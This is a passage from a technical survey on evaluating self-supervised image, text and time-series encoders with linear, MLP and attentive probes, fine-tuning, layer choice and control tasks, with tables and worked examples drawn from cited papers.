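However, these averages favour probes because two of the three transfer measures are themselves probe scores. Unsurprisingly, k-NN accuracy on ImageNet predicts k-NN accuracy elsewhere (0.96 for datasets with new categories). The best predictor of fine-tuned transfer was accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels.

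Full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a poor predictor even of fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets. The correlation was 0.73 for datasets with new categories and 0.61 for ImageNet categories in new styles, such as sketches and clip art. The probes and the two small-label tests all predicted it better, with much less compute. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the transfer datasets are small. Fine-tuning on them takes relatively few steps, as it does on a tenth of ImageNet, so the starting weights still affect the result. With the full ImageNet labels, several encoders reached almost the same fine-tuned accuracy, but their accuracy on other datasets differed a lot.

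The older evidence suggests that probe scores do not reliably predict accuracy after fine-tuning. *How Useful Is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (Newell and Deng, 2020), which Marks and colleagues cite, compared self-supervised methods on synthetic images and found no correlation between linear and fine-tuned performance. Kaiming He and colleagues argued that linear probing misses features that are strong but non-linear.

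Differences in the range of encoders tested probably explain much of the conflict. Suppose that two measures each equal an encoder's true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points across encoders, the measures correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the standard deviation is only 0.7 points, the correlation falls to about 0.33. Marks and colleagues' collection runs from a 2016 method that solves jigsaw puzzles to a masked model from 2023, so its encoders differ greatly in quality, while He and colleagues compare variants of one method on one architecture. A probe can therefore be good at telling a strong encoder from a weak one but poor at predicting which of two strong encoders will fine-tune better.

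### Normalisation

Marks and colleagues ran both probes with and without normalising each feature. Normalisation made no difference to DINO's scores, but it substantially raised those of encoders with unevenly scaled features, such as SimSiam (a crop-matching method) and MaskFeat (a masked one). The gain was often large for masked models, so a comparison without normalisation can make their features look worse than they are.

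A low fine-tuned score on a small dataset may also reflect the scale of the features. People usually leave out the normalisation layer when they fine-tune, presumably because the encoder can learn to rescale its own features. Marks and colleagues found that leaving it out works only if training is long enough. For MaskFeat, adding the layer before the new head raised accuracy greatly on datasets that allowed few training steps and only slightly on large ones.

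### Architecture or training task?

Masked models are usually vision transformers, while many crop-matching models are ResNets. Marks and colleagues argue that this difference in architecture, rather than the training task, explains why masked models gain so much from fine-tuning. They plotted fine-tuned accuracy against linear-probe accuracy for 26 encoders and fitted a regression line. Every vision transformer lay above the line, meaning that it fine-tuned better than its linear-probe score predicted. DINO and MoCo v3 were each tested with both architectures, and both fell below the line with a ResNet and above it with a vision transformer.

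The first half of this claim is right, since changing the architecture with the method fixed did change the relation between the two scores. But that doesn't show that the training task has no effect, and the ViT-B comparison at the start of this section suggests that it has a large one. All six encoders there have the same architecture, yet fine-tuning adds 6 to 7 points for DINO and MoCo v3 and 12 to 45 points for the three purely masked methods.

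*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) collects scores that give a rough idea of how much architecture and pretraining method each matter. BYOL, a crop-matching method, gains 3.4 points from fine-tuning on a ResNet-50 (74.3% to 77.7%). On ViT-B, DINO, which also matches crops, gains 5.5 points, and MAE, which uses masking, gains 15.9. Switching from a ResNet to a transformer therefore adds about 2 points to the gain, and switching from crop matching to masking adds about 10. The split is approximate because BYOL and DINO also differ in method, but architecture would have to matter far more than this to explain the masked models' scores.

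The way Marks and colleagues group methods may have hidden the effect. They count iBOT as a generative model, along with the masked models, although it is also trained to match crops. It has the smallest gap in the ViT-B comparison.

### Probes with a hidden layer

An MLP probe (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers between the frozen features and the class scores. It can use class boundaries that a linear probe can't, such as those of the XOR pattern, with class A at two opposite corners of a square and class B at the other two. Four hidden units are enough to compute

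|x + y| − |x − y|

which is 2 at both A corners, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −2 at both B corners.

He et al. ran something close to an MLP probe by fine-tuning only the last part of the network. ViT-L has 24 transformer blocks, each with an attention half and an MLP half. Training the MLP half of the last block along with the classifier raised MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%, and training the whole block raised it to 81.0%. Tuning four to six blocks brought accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 was ahead of MAE with a linear probe, but fell behind when they tuned one block and was 2.6 points behind when they tuned four.

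This is good evidence that the masked autoencoder's features contain class information in a non-linear form. But the extra readout, the MLP half of a ViT-L block, has about 8.4 million weights, compared with about 1 million in the linear probe, so some of the gain may come from what the added weights learned from ImageNet's labels.

### Probes that choose where to look

A vision transformer produces one vector per patch, but a linear probe needs one vector per image. If the experimenter averages 196 patches and the labelled object covers 20 of them, the object makes up only about a tenth of the average. A linear probe can give large weights to the features that identify the object, but those weights also magnify variation from the background.

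Crop-matching methods largely avoid the problem because they train a single vector to summarise the whole image. *Context Autoencoder* argues that these methods also learn to focus on the main object, since that is what most crops of an ImageNet photograph have in common. Masked models, in contrast, have to represent every patch, including background such as grass and sky.

An attentive probe learns which patches to use. In its simplest form it has one trainable vector u, called a query. For patch vectors x₁ to x_N, it computes

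a_i = exp(u·x_i) / Σ_j exp(u·x_j)

y = Σ a_i W_V x_i

and gives y to a linear classifier. The weights a_i add up to 1, and patches that match the query get more weight. W_V is a trainable matrix that transforms the patch vectors before the probe adds them up. With several queries, each has its own attention weights and supplies its own part of y. The encoder stays frozen throughout.

*Attention, Please!* compares many versions and proposes a light one with 32 queries. On ViT-B, this version has about 1.38 million trainable weights: 769,000 in the classifier, 590,000 in W_V and only 25,000 in the queries. It raised the masked autoencoder's ViT-B score from 67.7% to 75.6%, but raised DINO's only from 77.3% to 77.8%.

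The paper also tests the parts separately on the masked autoencoder, using 12 queries:

| How the probe combines patches | Without W_V | With W_V |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.7 | 68.0 |
| 12 learned queries | 72.1 | 75.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the attention. Adding a matrix before a linear classifier still gives a linear classifier, so both probes in the top row can represent exactly the same rules. The 1.3-point gain in that row must therefore come from differences in training. This is another sign that published linear probe scores can be lower than the best a linear classifier could achieve.

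Attention maps support the idea that the probe works by finding the object. When the researchers replaced one query's weights with a plain average, accuracy fell most if that query had concentrated on the object's location.

The gain depends on the encoder. For masked autoencoders, it shrinks from 17.2 points on the small ViT-S to 7.9 on ViT-B and 3.3 on ViT-L. It is largest, at 24.3 points, for DiT, a model trained to generate images. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) runs both a linear and an attentive probe on its encoders, which is becoming common practice.

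The pattern also appears in data other than photographs. *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* pretrained a masked autoencoder on the light spectra that chemists use to identify substances. A linear probe scored below fine-tuning on nine of eleven prediction tasks, and an attentive probe scored above the linear probe on ten of the eleven.

### Does a better readout predict better?

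Attentive probes bring frozen scores closer to fine-tuned ones, but that is not the same as ranking encoders in the right order. *Attention, Please!* gives fine-tuned scores for five ViT-B encoders:

| Encoder | k-NN | Linear | Attentive | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
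| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |

The attentive probe ranks these encoders in the same order as the linear probe, so it predicts the fine-tuned order no better. SimMIM, a masked method, scores 12.7 points below DINO with the attentive probe but a point above it after fine-tuning. On the six ViT-B encoders in *Context Autoencoder*, the attentive probe is the better predictor, with a rank correlation with fine-tuned accuracy of 0.55, compared with about 0.3 for the linear probe. Five or six encoders are too few to be conclusive, but neither set supports using an attentive probe score in place of fine-tuning.

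Part of the remaining gap comes from the training recipe. The fine-tuned scores are from the original papers, where training typically included heavy augmentation, such as blending pairs of images. He et al. turned off most of this augmentation for their linear probe because it lowered the probe's accuracy.

Closing the rest of the gap to full fine-tuning requires changing the encoder. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the encoder's existing weights, so it trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. On the masked autoencoder's ViT-B, the best LoRA setting reached 76.7% with 1.95 million trainable weights, about a point more than the attentive probe. Combining LoRA with the attentive probe reached 77.0% with 850,000 trainable weights, so adapting the encoder and improving the readout help in different ways. Full fine-tuning was still well ahead at 83.6%.

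### The scores of current encoders

For the strongest recent encoders, the choice of probe matters less. *Attention, Please!* gives these ImageNet scores for frozen ViT-L encoders:

| Encoder | Pretraining | k-NN | Linear | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Masked images | 58.2 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 77.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| AIMv2 | Predicting images and text in sequence | 80.8 | 84.8 | 85.9 |
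| DINOv2 | Crops and masking | 83.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with captions | 84.4 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| DINOv3 | Crops and masking | 85.3 | 86.6 | 87.1 |

A linear probe on DINOv3 is more accurate than the fully fine-tuned masked autoencoder of the same size, which scored 85.9%. Frozen features can now reach accuracy that once required fine-tuning. This doesn't show that DINOv3's training task is better, because DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images and the masked autoencoder from 1.3 million.

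The readout can still affect a close comparison. SigLIP 2 is 1.4 points behind DINOv3 with a linear probe but only 0.1 behind with an attentive probe. SigLIP 2's linear score uses the average of the patch features, which may put it at a disadvantage.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports that its largest encoder, with 7 billion parameters, averages 93.0% linear-probe accuracy on twelve smaller datasets, ranging from 81.1% on scenes to 99.7% on flowers. It scores 95% or more on half of them, so these tests leave little room to separate it from competing encoders. DINOv3's developers released a trained ImageNet linear head only for this model, so *CanViT* had to fit its own for the smaller encoders.

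*Attention, Please!* gives no fine-tuned scores for the encoders from CLIP downward. Fine-tuning takes too much compute at this scale, and fewer groups report it. It is therefore much less certain whether probes predict the fine-tuned ranking for current encoders than for older ones. The question matters less to people who plan to keep the encoder frozen, because the probe score then measures the accuracy they will get.

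### A test on time series

In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) asked whether these findings also hold for sequences of measurements, such as electricity use or motion-sensor readings. They pretrained the same eight-layer transformer with seven self-supervised methods on about 680,000 series, then tested it with a linear probe, an MLP probe and full fine-tuning.

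Each test had its own control. For the probes, it was the same readout on a frozen encoder with random weights. For fine-tuning, it was the same network trained from scratch. The table gives the share of method and dataset pairs in which the pretrained encoder beat its control:

| Task | Linear probe | MLP probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, scored by event | 94% | 97% | 69% |
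| Anomaly detection, point-adjusted score | 54% | 74% | 60% |
| Classification | 46% | 40% | 67% |
| Forecasting, squared error | 18% | 31% | 9% |

If pretraining made no difference, the pretrained encoder would beat the randomly initialised one about half the time. On either probe, pretraining appears not to help classification overall, yet pretrained weights are usually a better starting point for fine-tuning than random ones. In event-based anomaly detection, by contrast, pretrained features almost always beat random features, but much of that advantage disappears when the randomly initialised encoder is also trained.

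The ranking of methods also changed. LeJEPA, which trains an encoder to give matching features to two altered versions of a series, had the highest accuracy on five of nine classification datasets with a linear probe but on only two after fine-tuning. In forecasting, though, pretraining was rarely worth it by either test, and training from scratch did better in more than 90% of the fine-tuning comparisons.

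The win rates give a tiny lead the same weight as a large one, and they don't show the big differences between datasets. On a handwriting dataset, LeJEPA's linear-probe accuracy was more than three times that of the random encoder. Still, Major and colleagues kept the architecture, data and training budget comparable, so differences in network design can't explain the change in ranking.

### When fine-tuning does worse than a probe

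Given enough labels, fine-tuning is nearly always more accurate than a linear probe on test data that resemble the training data, but it can be less accurate when the test data differ. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two on ten datasets with a shift between training and test data, for example from photographs to sketches. On average, fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate on test data like the training data and 7 points less accurate on the shifted data.

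They attribute this to feature distortion, which a very small network can illustrate. The network computes one feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and a score, v·h. The correct score is always x₁ + x₂, and its sign gives the class. After pretraining, b₁ = b₂ = 1, which gives the ideal feature. The labelled training data contain only two inputs, (1, 0) with target 1 and (−1, 0) with target −1. The new head, v, starts at 0.

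A linear probe changes only v. It converges to v = 1 and gives the correct score for every input, including those with a non-zero x₂, which were absent from its training data.

Fine-tuning changes the feature as well. With squared error and r = vb₁ − 1, each step of gradient descent makes the changes

Δv = −ηrb₁,  Δb₁ = −ηrv,  Δb₂ = 0

where η is the learning rate. b₂ stays the same because x₂ is zero in all the training data. If the steps are small, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, and training ends when vb₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27.

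Both training inputs now have exactly the right score. But the test input (1, −1.2), whose correct score is −0.2, gets 0.79 × (1.27 − 1.2), or about 0.06, so the fine-tuned network picks the wrong class. Training stretched the feature along the direction of the training inputs and left the other direction unchanged, so the network now gives the first direction too much weight relative to the other.

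The damage comes from starting with a poor head. At v = 0 the error is large, so training changes the encoder while the head is still being learned. At the linear probe's solution, v = 1, the error is zero and the feature doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training a linear probe first and fine-tuning from there. In their experiments, this method was 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points more accurate on shifted data.

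Marks and colleagues' transfer tests refit every readout or network to labels from the new dataset, but Kumar and colleagues' networks get no labels from the shifted data. Their result also depends on good pretrained features. If pretraining had given b₂ the wrong value in the example, the linear probe would have made errors on the shifted data too.

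## Which layer should be probed?

Most of the image scores so far come from a network's last features, but these are not always the best to probe. The best layer depends on how similar the probe's task is to the one the network learned.

### Accuracy by depth

Later layers are usually better for the task the network was trained on. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged each channel over the whole image, so each probe had one input feature per channel.

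| Stage of the network | Features per probe | Error after each block (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 99 |
| First | 256 | 94, 89, 88 |
| Second | 512 | 87, 82, 79, 76 |
| Third | 1,024 | 77, 69, 67, 62, 57, 51 |
| Fourth | 2,048 | 41, 39, 31 |

The error falls at every step except one, where it rises from 76% to 77%. The top row puts the pixels at a disadvantage, because averaging reduced each photograph to its mean red, green and blue. But the growing number of features can't explain the whole trend, because the error still drops by 26 points in the third stage, where every probe has 1,024 features.

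The training loss acts only on the network's output, so it directly rewards linear separability only in the last features, and separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Any gain in linear separability from one layer to the next has to come from a nonlinear step. A linear probe's weights can include the matrix of any linear layer, so with enough labels, the best linear probe after a purely linear layer can't do better than the best one before it. It will do worse if the layer removes directions that the task needs.

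Early-layer features with a low linear-probe score can still be a better input for later layers than features with a higher score. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) trains a network one layer at a time, giving each layer a small auxiliary classifier. With the simplest auxiliary classifier, linear separability rose fastest in the early layers, but it levelled off sooner and ended lower than with deeper classifiers.

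### The nearest mean at every layer

The prototype rule can also be applied at any depth. Write h_j(x) for the features at layer j, μ_c^j for the mean of class c's training features there, and ŷ(x) for the network's own prediction. The nearest-class-centre mismatch at layer j is the share of N inputs on which the two disagree:

Λ_j = (1/N) · #{ i : argmin_c ‖h_j(x_i) − μ_c^j‖ ≠ ŷ(x_i) }

Λ_j is defined like an error rate, but with the network's prediction in place of the true label. The prototype rule's accuracy at layer j can therefore differ from head accuracy by at most Λ_j. On training images that the network classifies correctly, Λ_j equals the rule's error rate.

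Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, measured the mismatch between the prototype rule and the network's predictions in ResNets on five image datasets and in BERT on four two-class text tasks. They conjectured that once a network makes no training errors, the mismatch never rises from one layer to the next, on training or test data. They did not prove this but report a clear ordering of this kind for both images and text. Sometimes the prototype rule already matched the network's predictions several layers before the end.

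The mismatch can fall because classes become tighter or because their means become better spaced. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured both in three architectures trained on five image datasets. The spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept moving towards equal spacing through the full depth of the network. The mismatch levelled off later than the within-class spread, perhaps because better-spaced means kept correcting errors after the clusters had stopped tightening.

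The mismatch reached zero in the shallower layers on MNIST and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but only in the last layers on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 was also an exception to the pattern for spread, which hardly fell there during training. Parker and colleagues used only training images, so their curves show where a network finishes fitting its labels. Prototype accuracy on new images may follow a different curve.

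### What the late layers lose

When a network is trained on an easy dataset, its later layers can add little to linear probe accuracy. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted linear probes to every layer of image classifiers. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe reached 98% of its final accuracy at layer 7 of 19. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. A ResNet-34 needed more of its depth, reaching 95% of its final accuracy at layer 20 and 98% at layer 29. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel.

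Inside the tunnel, the features come to vary noticeably in only about as many directions as there are classes. This does no harm on CIFAR-10, whose ten class means span at most nine directions, but a different task may need the lost directions. When Masarczyk and colleagues fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to the same networks, accuracy fell in the tunnel, and the best layer was usually the last one before it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and transferred worse, consistent with Galanti and colleagues' results on encoders trained on few classes.

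The choice of layer also changes how much a network seems to have forgotten. After a VGG-19 had trained on a second set of five classes, a new probe for the first five scored 74.4% at the end of the extractor and 56.1% after the tunnel.

Some of the loss comes from the shape of the network. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct each convolutional layer's input from its output, using a linear decoder on small patches. In seven of the nine ImageNet networks they tested, the share of variance recovered fell from almost 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last (excluding layers with 1×1 filters). But layers with random weights also lost information, and the effect of training on this loss differed between architectures. Compression predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. A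 layer loses more when its input varies in many more directions than it has output channels.

### Language models peak in the middle

A language model's last layer has to produce scores for the next token, which requires details about the coming word that may reveal little about the text's topic or tone. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored features from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had earlier found a gain of at least 2% in each of three models.

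These scores don't show how much information the last layer has lost. Only ten of the 32 tasks are ordinary classification. Most of the others, such as clustering and rating the similarity of two sentences, depend on distances or angles between feature vectors. Scores on those tasks, like k-NN accuracy, can fall when the features are stretched in an unhelpful direction, even if a linear probe could still recover everything.

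Skean and colleagues attribute the mid-depth peak to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from those before it. In their ImageNet probes, accuracy rose up to the last layers in four vision transformers: BEiT, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder and a model trained on labels. In AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

The comparison suggests that autoregression is one cause, but it can't be the only one. BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides, and its intermediate layers also beat its last one on the text tasks. ImageNet classification is also only one task, and an encoder whose last layer is best for recognising objects may have a different best layer for another task.

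### The best layer depends on the task

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of three large frozen encoders, including DINOv2, on several kinds of task. On questions that require reading text in an image, DINOv2 did best with features from its middle layers and much worse with those from its last layers. Their own encoder, trained to match images with captions, had good features for almost every task, but at different depths and mostly well before the output.

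They then connected a language model to one of three layers of this encoder and trained the encoder further. The results include a captioning score that can exceed 100.

| Layer used | Text, charts and documents | Questions about images | Captioning | Average, including video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 112.8 | 76.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 115.7 | 78.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 76.5 | 116.7 | 75.9 |

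The last layer is 9 points behind on text and charts, level on general questions, and slightly ahead on captioning, the task closest to the encoder's original training. Training the encoder further did not remove the disadvantage on text and charts.

Probing only the last layer can also hide progress. Bolya and colleagues improved the standard recipe for caption-matching encoders in several steps and tested frozen features on object detection in COCO. The best layer's average precision rose by almost 10 points in total, while the last layer's stopped improving after the first few steps. They suggest that the final layers (about six in their ViT-L) act as a decoder, turning general features into a single vector for comparison with a caption.

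A late layer can still be the best one. After the encoder's last three layers were removed and it was trained together with a language model, its new last layer performed best in every category. This included locating objects from a description, although the new training data contained no examples of that task.

### Layers that researchers discard

Many self-supervised methods add a decoder of this kind on purpose. SimCLR puts a small network called a projector, or projection head, on top of the encoder and computes the loss by comparing the projector's outputs for different images. Researchers discard the projector after training. Balestriero and colleagues note that features from before the projector work better on later tasks.

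The reason lies in what the loss demands. SimCLR makes two altered copies of an image, x₁ and x₂, for instance by cropping and changing the colours. If g is the projector, training pushes

g(h(x₁)) ≈ g(h(x₂))

while keeping different images apart. Suppose h has one feature for shape and one for colour. If g ignores colour, the two outputs can match even though h(x₁) and h(x₂) differ, so the encoder can keep its colour feature. Without a projector, the loss would act on h directly and push it to drop colour, which a later probe might need to tell one flower from another. The projector only makes room for such features, since nothing in this loss rewards the encoder for keeping them.

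A deep decoder similarly protects the last layers of a masked autoencoder's encoder. Which layer counts as "the last layer" therefore depends on where the developers cut the network. They remove the layers nearest the loss from DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder before probing, but leave them in a language model. This difference may explain part of the contrast that Skean and colleagues attribute to autoregression. The explanation doesn't cover BEiT, which has only one linear layer between its last transformer block and its loss.

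### Moving a probe between layers

Every layer of a typical transformer produces vectors of the same length, so an experimenter can train a probe at one layer and test it at another. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) did this with six tabular foundation models in *Is One Layer Enough?*. Such a model reads a whole table in which some rows have labels, and predicts the missing labels without updating its weights. Balef and colleagues used only rows whose labels the model could not see, because the model's vectors for labelled rows already contain the label.

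Their logistic-regression probes worked better when moved to a later layer than when moved to an earlier one. The structure of a transformer suggests why. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so if u is the sum of the updates between layers i and j, a probe with weights w gives

w·h_j = w·h_i + w·u

A probe trained at layer i keeps working at a later layer j if the updates between them leave its score unchanged or move it in the right direction. But a probe trained at layer j may rely on directions that carry no useful information at layer i. Balef and colleagues conclude that each layer adds new features while preserving earlier ones. Their evidence concerns the label the model is trying to predict, so it is consistent with late layers losing other information.

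They also applied each model's own decoder, the equivalent of a head, to earlier layers. It often did badly where a decoder trained for that layer did well. A poor score from the model's own decoder may therefore mean only that the earlier layer's information is in a different format. Measuring what information is available in a layer requires a probe fitted to that layer.

### Choosing the best layer fairly

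Testing every layer and reporting the best test score overstates accuracy, just as choosing a learning rate on the test set does. Suppose a network has 24 layers, each with a true probe accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 1,000 images. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 24 scores would average about 82.5%.

Probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the excess. If the chance errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.8 it falls from 2.5 points to 1.1. It is smaller still when one layer is clearly the best.

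Subtracting the last layer's score from the best layer's gives a gain that includes this bias. Luck could explain part of a 2-point gain, but not the 16-point gain that Skean and colleagues report. The bias is clearer in Ben-Shaul and Dekel's results. They added a penalty that pulls features towards their class means from a chosen layer onwards, and used the test set to choose the starting layer and the penalty's strength, so the improvements they report over ordinary training are probably too large.

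The layer can be chosen with a validation split, like a probe's other settings. The experimenter fits a probe to each layer on the training set, chooses the layer with the highest validation accuracy, and scores only that layer's probe on the test set. The chosen probe's validation score is still inflated, but its test score is not, because the test images played no part in the choice. With a small validation set, the experimenter may pick a slightly worse layer, which lowers accuracy somewhat but doesn't bias the test score.

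Comparing encoders for a new task requires a separate search for the best layer in each one, because any fixed depth will suit some encoders better than others. Bolya and colleagues searched for the best intermediate layer of every rival encoder before comparing them as inputs to a language model. The right layer for measuring the probe gap is the one that feeds the head. At any other layer, the difference between probe and head accuracy reflects both the quality of the readout and the effect of depth.

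### Layers of different sizes

Convolutional networks raise a further difficulty, because their layers can differ enormously in size. Some early layers of Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, have a few million features, and a linear probe on one of them can take up several gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each probe 1,000 features chosen at random. The probe used a quarter of the features in a layer with 4,000, but less than 0.3% of those in a layer with 426,320. They concluded that the problem had no simple, fair solution.

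Averaging each channel over the image, as was done for ResNet-50, discards information about where things are. This probably hurts early layers most, because their features describe small patches. If every feature is kept instead, a linear probe on a very large layer can memorise a small training set. Prototype and k-NN probes have no weights to overfit, but irrelevant features add noise to their distances.

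Comparisons are safest between layers of equal width, such as the blocks within one ResNet stage. When widths differ, an experimenter can repeat the sweep with several feature counts and averaging methods, and trust only the differences that persist.

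## How much of a probe's score belongs to the representation?

When a probe labels 75% of test images correctly, that score depends on the encoder, the probe, the number of labelled examples and which images happen to be in the test set. Researchers separate these influences by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

### Four sources of error

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split a linear probe's test error into four parts:

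- Approximation error is what would remain with the best possible weights for that architecture.
- Usability error is the extra error from learning the features by self-supervision, even with unlimited images and labels.
- Probe generalisation error comes from fitting the probe to a limited number of labels.
- Encoder generalisation error comes from pretraining the encoder on a limited number of images.

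Dubois and colleagues measure each part by reusing one encoder and changing which images train and test the probe, because pretraining new encoders would take too much compute.

| Error | Encoder | Probe trained on | Probe tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | Same architecture, trained with labels | Training images | The same images |
| E₂ | Self-supervised | Training images | The same images |
| E₃ | Self-supervised | One part of the training images | The other part |
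| E₄ | Self-supervised | Training images | Test images |

Approximation error is E₁, usability error is E₂ − E₁, probe generalisation error is E₃ − E₂ and encoder generalisation error is E₄ − E₃. The four add up to E₄, the usual test error. If E₁ to E₄ are 1%, 4%, 23% and 25%, then approximation accounts for 1 percentage point of the test error, usability for 3, probe generalisation for 19 and encoder generalisation for 2.

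Usability and probe generalisation often trade off, as two extreme encoders show. If an encoder gives every image the same features, a probe does equally badly on training images and new ones, so all its error is usability error. If an encoder instead gives every training image a feature of its own, a linear probe can fit every training label but learns nothing about new images.

Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 encoders on ImageNet. Usability error was once the largest component, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation error has since become the largest. Approximation error was negligible and encoder generalisation error was small. Encoders trained by reconstruction, such as masked autoencoders, had high usability error, which is consistent with their weak linear-probe scores and strong scores after fine-tuning.

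More feature dimensions improved usability but worsened probe generalisation. For one small vision transformer, cutting the feature dimensions from 1,536 to 384 lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 77.0% with all labels, but raised it from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labels per class.

The method probably overstates probe generalisation. A fitted probe does unusually well on its own training images, so E₂ is lower than the error of the best linear probe on unlimited data. Some of the gap between E₂ and E₃ should therefore be attributed to usability. The split is still informative, because a formula with two fitted parameters used the estimated parts to predict accuracy well at different label counts (R² = 0.94 on held-out settings). The method works only when the probe's training images were also in the encoder's pretraining set, which rules out most transfer tests.

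### What would an untrained encoder score?

A simple control, also used in the time-series study by Major and colleagues, is to run the same probe on an encoder with random weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with ELMo, a language model that passes word vectors through two recurrent layers. They kept the trained word vectors but left the recurrent layers untrained.

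One task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first recurrent layer and 96.3% on the untrained version, so training that layer added less than a point. In the second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, and it scored 89.7% on the trained layer and 79.9% on the untrained one. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe needs little more than the word's identity to tag it. Grammatical dependence varies more with the sentence.

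A trained encoder differs from a random one in many ways. To test these differences separately, Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer and measured how much of the layer's input a decoder could reconstruct. Copying the directions in which the weights act (their singular vectors) raised reconstruction in 11 of 13 models, while copying how strongly the weights stretch each direction tended to lower it.

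### Random labels

Another control keeps the encoder and replaces the labels. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each distinct word receives a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always be tagged as a preposition, for example. Knowledge of grammar can't help, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

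| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, so the probe's high score is poor evidence that the features represent parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer barely lowers the score on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

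Selectivity doesn't measure how much of the score comes from the representation, because a linear probe that can memorise 71% of random tags doesn't necessarily rely on memorisation when it predicts real ones.

Control accuracy also depends on the encoder. These are Hewitt and Liang's results for one kind of linear probe on three sets of features:

| Features | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
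|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe has the same form in every row, so the 10-point range on random tags must come from how easily it can identify each word from the features. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the second-layer probe relies less on word identity, although it scores slightly lower than the first-layer probe. But the range also undermines the idea that only the probe can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its method, which reads out tags through a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags. Selectivity would have ranked this method as the worst probe tested, which contradicts the paper's other evidence.

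A control task is most useful when it targets a shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

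### Counting the effort

Accuracy shows how well a probe ends up, but not how many labels it needed to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in the score. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the features, while only the sender has the labels. A good representation lets the sender transmit the labels in few bits:

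1. Send the first small block of labels with no help from the features, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
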